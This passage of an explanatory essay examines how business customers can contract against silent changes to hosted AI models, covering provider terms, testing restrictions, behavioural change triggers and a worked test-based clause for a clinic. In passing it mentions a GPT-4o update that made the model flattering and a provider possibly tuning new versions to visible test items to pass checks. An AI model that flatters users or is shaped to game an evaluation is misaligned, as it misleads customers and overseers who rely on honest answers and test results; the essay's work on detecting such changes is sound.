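OpenAI comes closest to a contractual promise about change. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, it may update its services periodically but must email the customer if an update "materially reduces" the services' functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, and must give 30 days' written notice to end it. This right doesn't cover beta features, which OpenAI can change at any time without notice. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found the same right to end the agreement in a version dated January 1, 2026.

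The right would do little for the clinic. OpenAI doesn't have to send the email before the update. "Functionality" might mean features, such as image reading, rather than the quality of a letter. Five business days is a short time to test a replacement. Leaving could also be expensive, because any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due at once unless the customer terminates "for cause". Leaving after a downgrade may not count as terminating for cause, since the customer can do it even if OpenAI hasn't broken the agreement.

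OpenAI also guarantees that its services will match its documentation "in all material respects", which may give the customer their best argument. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. If that page counts as documentation, a large change in a snapshot's behaviour could break the guarantee. But the customer would have to convince an arbitrator that the change was material, with no agreed way to measure it. The same agreement also disclaims any promise that the services will meet the customer's expectations.

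Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no comparable clause on updates. Anthropic provides its services and outputs "as is" and "as available", and disclaims any warranty that might arise from "course of dealing or performance", meaning how the two sides have acted in the past. A customer therefore could not easily argue that a year of good letters amounted to a promise of more. According to ConductAtlas, these terms date from June 2025 and were still in force in October 2026.

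Anthropic's promise to keep the weights behind an identifier fixed appears on a page of its developer documentation. The contract incorporates several other documents, including the usage policy and the pricing page, but not that page. A customer who wants to enforce the promise should have it written into a signed agreement. The agreement should also include the 60 days' notice before retirement, because Anthropic can end the whole contract on 30 days' notice. Customers can end it at any time without giving a reason.

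Google Cloud has promised much longer notice of withdrawals. Its terms from 2021 required 12 months' notice before it discontinued a service, and ConductAtlas describes a similar duty in 2026. Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts*, a collection of real contract wording, includes a version from Google Cloud agreements that also covers "material functionality", but doesn't require notice if Google replaces what it withdraws with something "materially similar".

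That exception defines sameness by function but gives no test for it. Google could argue that a newer Gemini model is materially similar to the old one, or that one model among many is neither a service nor a material function. A customer whose prompts fail on the newer model would disagree, and the wording wouldn't settle the dispute.

Google Cloud offers something closer to pinning for some software that customers install themselves. It normally maintains the current release of its "Premium Software" and the two before it, and gives a year's notice before ending maintenance. But it can change or withdraw preview models without notice.

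Suing over a changed model would rarely be worthwhile. Both OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If the clinic pays $6,000 a year and spends $40,000 finding and correcting bad letters, it could recover at most $6,000. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less. A right to keep the old version for a while, or to leave cheaply, is therefore worth more to most customers than a claim for damages.

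FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model* describes what a buyer should ask for. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends that contracts oblige suppliers to do enough of the following for the customer to plan upgrades:

- number their versions and publish release notes that describe changes in behaviour
- tell customers about new versions and planned withdrawals
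- let customers try a new version in a separate test environment
- leave the version in use unaffected until the customer has finished moving

The last item goes well beyond the standard terms because it has no end date. But FINOS doesn't specify how large a change in behaviour must be before the provider has to treat it as a new version. A provider could accept the whole list and still tighten a classifier without telling anyone, on the grounds that the version was the same.

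### May the customer run the test?

A clause about behaviour is useless if the customer can't legally test the model. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict testing in some way. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, although it had the second-highest score for transparency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader restrictions on competing products, which a provider could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Among the hosting companies, Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

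The broader restrictions probably don't stop a customer from checking its own product. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids them from using its services to build a competing product. A clinic that reruns 1,000 letters does neither. The risk is greater for a customer that also sells AI, or for a testing company that works for several rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under its competing-product clause, and according to Abraham and Bucknall, press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

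Google Cloud has a more specific rule, which lets customers run benchmarks themselves but not through a third party. They can publish the results only if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let Google benchmark their own public products. Google last clarified these rights in December 2025. The rule is reasonable for published comparisons, but it would cause problems for a contract that relies on an independent tester with secret test items. The customer would need Google's permission to appoint the tester, and would have to reveal the secret items before publishing a result.

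Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. A business customer that wants to prove a breach of contract has a commercial purpose, so it might not qualify. Its contract should therefore let it, or a tester it appoints, run the agreed tests, keep the answers and show them to an arbitrator.

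### Three triggers

The behavioural triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose in place of vague legal terms come in three kinds, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
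| Drift | A measurable shift in answers across a large set of prompts, or in how reliably the model follows a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool access, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Record the change in a log within a fixed time |

The proposal's main strength is that its requirements are proportionate to the change. A developer that rewrites one line of a system prompt would log the edit. If the new line made the model refuse far fewer dangerous requests, the developer would also have to repeat the safety evaluation. Under a single threshold, regulators would have to choose between demanding a full evaluation for trivial edits and hearing nothing about most changes.

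Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the limits. They designed the system for regulators, so a customer would need to adapt it. The clinic needs the trigger to lead to a warning and a choice, because repeating a safety evaluation wouldn't fix its blank letters and an updated document might not mention them.

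The component list also leaves out the weights and the serving software. Under the proposal, new weights would lead to disclosure only if they set off one of the other two triggers. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o might have set off neither, depending on whether the test prompts measured flattery. A contract can fix this by adding weights, numerical precision and serving software to the list.

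### A clause for the clinic

The clinic could propose these terms to its provider:

1. The baseline is the service the clinic accepts on the day it signs, together with that service's answers to every test item, collected five times.
2. The test has 1,000 items from the clinic's own work. The provider can see 700 of them, and an independent tester keeps the other 300 secret.
3. The tester compares the five baseline runs with each other and calculates how many items, on average, pass in one run and fail in another.
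4. A change is *material* if more than 10 items newly fail beyond that average, or if any of 50 critical items that always passed now fails in all five runs.
5. The provider announces planned changes 30 days ahead and offers the new version for testing during that time.
6. After a material change, the clinic can have a service that still passes the test for another six months, or leave without paying the rest of any minimum commitment.
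7. The provider can make an urgent safety fix immediately. It must disclose the fix within two business days and let the tester rerun the test within a week. If the change is material, the clinic can leave, but it can't have the fix reversed.

The numbers are invented examples, and a bank or a game studio would choose different ones. The clause works much like the change control plans the FDA approves for medical devices.

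The fixed baseline in the first term stops small changes from adding up. The clinic should replace it only in writing. The clinic must also keep everything on its side of the test fixed, including its prompts, settings and reference documents. Otherwise the provider could reasonably blame a failure on the clinic's edits.

Each item needs a pass rule that two people would apply the same way. A letter, for example, might pass if it names the right drug and dose and doesn't turn a suggestion into an instruction. If an AI model grades the items, the parties have to pin that model too, because a change in the grader would look like a change in the service. The safest choice is an open model that the tester runs on its own machine.

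The 50 critical items should include a few overdose letters. A random set of 1,000 would contain about 20, so if a classifier blanked half of them, the ten failures would still be within the general limit.

The secret items can't be completely secret, because the provider receives every request. The tester can only hide which requests belong to the test, by mixing them with real letters and sending them from an ordinary account. Existing terms help somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' content unless the customer agrees. The tester should collect baseline answers for a large reserve of extra items at the start, while the old version is still available.

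The sixth term requires only that the service pass the test. The provider could therefore move the snapshot to newer chips, replace its serving software or even retrain the model, as long as the results stayed within the limit. This is the main advantage of a behavioural clause for the provider, because a clause that froze the whole configuration would oblige it to keep old hardware running for one customer.

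The clinic also doesn't have to prove what caused a change or that anyone was at fault, which an outside test usually can't show. In return, the provider doesn't automatically owe damages for a material change it announced properly, but it must give the clinic time to adapt or a way to leave the contract.

Providers' terms already include exceptions like the one for urgent fixes. OpenAI can suspend its service without notice in a security emergency, but must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. Google Cloud can drop the one-year notice for old software to deal with a material security risk. The clinic's exception needs a similar limit, such as a serious risk of harm, an active attack or a legal order. "Safety" alone would be too broad, because a provider could describe most changes to a classifier that way.

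A clause binds only the company that signs it. Anthropic says that it isn't responsible for cloud platforms run by others, and that changes to them may materially affect customers. If the clinic reached Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, it would need the clause in its contract with Amazon, and Amazon would need matching promises from Anthropic.

### Forty new failures

Suppose the provider announces a new version, and the tester runs all 1,000 items on it. Both versions pass 900, but 40 items that used to pass now fail, and 40 that used to fail now pass. When the tester compares two runs of the old version, 15 items newly fail by chance. That leaves 40 − 15 = 25 excess failures, above the limit of 10, so the change is material even though the pass rate is the same.

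The following mix of items would produce those numbers:

| Number of items | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | Always pass | Always pass |
| 25 | Always pass | Always fail |
| 60 | Pass half the time | Pass half the time |
| 25 | Always fail | Always pass |
| 45 | Always fail | Always fail |

In any single run, about 30 of the 60 borderline items pass, so each version passes about 900 in total. The chance that a borderline item passes in one run and fails in the next is ½ × ½, or a quarter, which gives 60 × ¼ = 15 new failures even if the model has not changed. The other 25 are real losses. Items in an actual test would have many different pass rates, so subtracting chance failures this way would give only an estimate.

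The 40 new failures are the negative flips described earlier. They make up 4.4% of the 900 items the old version passed, and chance accounts for 1.7 percentage points of that. Equal gains don't make up for these losses. Over several months, the clinic's staff will have learned which kinds of letters the tool gets wrong. They check those by hand and have stopped checking the kinds it always gets right. The 25 losses therefore go out to family physicians unnoticed, while the 25 gains save staff a little work on letters they were already checking.

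A contract that mentioned only accuracy would therefore give the clinic no protection in this case. A contract that allowed no new failures would be just as bad for the provider, because even an unchanged model would produce some in almost every test. If the limit is 15 + 10 = 25 new failures and the borderline items vary independently, an unchanged model would exceed the limit by chance in fewer than one test in 500. Real losses would be hard to distinguish from chance in a much smaller test (see the discussion of sample sizes).

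The tester can also use the five repeated runs to identify which items have really changed. The chance that a borderline item passes all five runs of the old version and then fails all five runs of the new one is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Among 60 such items, the tester would expect to mislabel far fewer than one. All 25 real losses would fit this pattern, so the tester could give both sides a list of the affected letters. If 18 of them mention an overdose, the provider can investigate how the new version handles overdoses and may be able to fix the problem before it goes live.

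This strict condition would almost always miss an item whose pass rate falls from 100% to 60%. The item would fail in two of every five letters on average, but it would fail all five new runs only about 1% of the time. The clause applies the strict condition only to critical items. For all other items it counts ordinary new failures, so a partial decline across many items would still add to the total.

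### Would it work in practice?

The provider could tune every new version on the 700 items it can see. The 300 secret items are meant to reveal this. If an update lost 1 visible item and 12 secret items beyond the noise floor, the loss rates would be 0.1% and 4%, and tuning would be a likely explanation. Abraham and Bucknall expect secret or rotating prompts to reduce this problem but not remove it.

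A contract can deter a provider from rigging the test in a way outside researchers can't. OpenAI's limit on liability doesn't apply to willful misconduct, so under similar terms a provider would risk far more by rigging the test than by failing it. The only exception to Anthropic's limit covers the duties it and its customers have to defend and compensate each other over third-party claims, so customers would have to negotiate another exception for rigged tests.

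A more serious objection is that customers need different tests. Shorter answers might suit a shop but ruin a legal research tool, and no provider can delay a release until every customer's test passes. But notice, a trial period and a limited right to stay on the old version can be the same for every customer, and each customer can write and pay for its own test.

This would still be a burden on the provider. A new set of weights would probably fail many customers' tests at once, and each of those customers could ask for six more months of a model that passes. The provider would then have to keep running the old model on chips it wants for the new one. That is a good reason to put an end date on the right to stay on the old model, and the provider could fairly charge extra for that right.

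Small customers are harder to help. Anthropic accepts individual changes to its terms only in a signed document, and a two-person company that buys access online has nobody to negotiate with. An industry body such as FINOS might help by writing one test for letters about loans, which many banks could adopt and a single tester could run. A small lender could then rely on the published result, even without a clause in its own contract.

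Notice wouldn't delay urgent safety fixes, because the clause lets the provider act first and explain afterwards. The provider might be tempted to call every change urgent, but that would only gain it time. The change would still be tested, and the clinic could still leave if the results were bad. The clause doesn't let the clinic keep an unsafe service, so when stability and safety conflict, the clinic has to accept the fix or go elsewhere.

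The explanation can leave out the classifier's threshold, as with the changes to Fable 5's safeguards. For the overdose letters, the provider could report that on a certain date it made its self-harm output classifier stricter, and that blocked answers on the visible items rose from 0 to 18.

For a subject such as biological weapons, even the direction of a change could be useful to an attacker with a customer account. The provider could give those details only to the independent tester. OpenAI already limits access to its security audit reports similarly, letting customers request them once a year and requiring them to keep the reports confidential.

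To keep customers from ignoring frequent notices, the contract can reserve emails for planned changes and for any test result that crosses the limit, and leave the full log for software to read. This requires a machine-readable log, which only two of the nine developers offered when Abraham and Bucknall looked.

A customer can prove that a provider changed a sentence in a contract much more easily than that it changed a classifier, because providers keep careful records of changes to their terms. Google Cloud publishes dated summaries of these changes, and in April 2026 it recorded that Looker Studio was now called Data Studio. ConductAtlas also stores a hash of each version of the terms it captures.

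### Behaviour alone, or components too?

The parties could leave out the log and rely entirely on the test, or do the reverse. Several of the changes described earlier show what each approach would miss:

| Change | Behavioural test alone | Component log alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter self-harm classifier | Found if the test includes overdose letters | Recorded |
| Move to newer chips | Probably nothing material to find | Recorded if hardware is on the list |
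| GPT-4o's flattering weights | Found if the test measures flattery | Recorded as new weights, with no mention of flattery |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Found if the test has hard enough tasks | Recorded |
| Faults on Anthropic's servers | Found if enough test requests reach a faulty server | At most a routine update |

The test alone is the simpler rule and leaves the provider the most freedom. The provider can change anything, keep its methods private and owe the customer nothing as long as the results stay within the limit. The test also covers accidents, which no log can record until someone notices them. If the clause had applied to the faults of 2025, Anthropic's customers could have used their rights without waiting for the company to find the cause.

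But a test covers only the prompts in it. The clinic might start writing letters about a new drug next year, and the test would include no prompts for them. Staff who read a log entry about a stricter medication classifier would know to try some. The log also lists planned changes, which the test can detect only after they take effect, when the first bad letters may already have gone out.

The log alone has the opposite weakness, because it treats a trivial change and a disastrous one alike. It also depends on a list that will go out of date as providers add new settings. A final item covering "anything else that can affect answers" would help, but it would bring back some of the vagueness the list was meant to remove.

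A component list and a behavioural test work better together. When a listed component changes, the provider logs the change and reruns the test, but only a material test result gives the customer the right to stay or leave. The provider then doesn't have to judge whether each change is important. OpenAI misjudged this when it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle.

This arrangement also reduces the number of test requests. One full test of the new service takes 5,000 requests, so testing daily would take about 1.8 million a year. Testing once a month and after each of 20 log entries would take 160,000. The tester could still run a few critical items every day to catch a sudden fault between full tests.

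The customer can also check the test results and the log against each other. If the tester finds a material change that the log doesn't explain, the provider has either missed a fault or not kept the log properly. The clause should give the provider a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to find out which and tell the customer.
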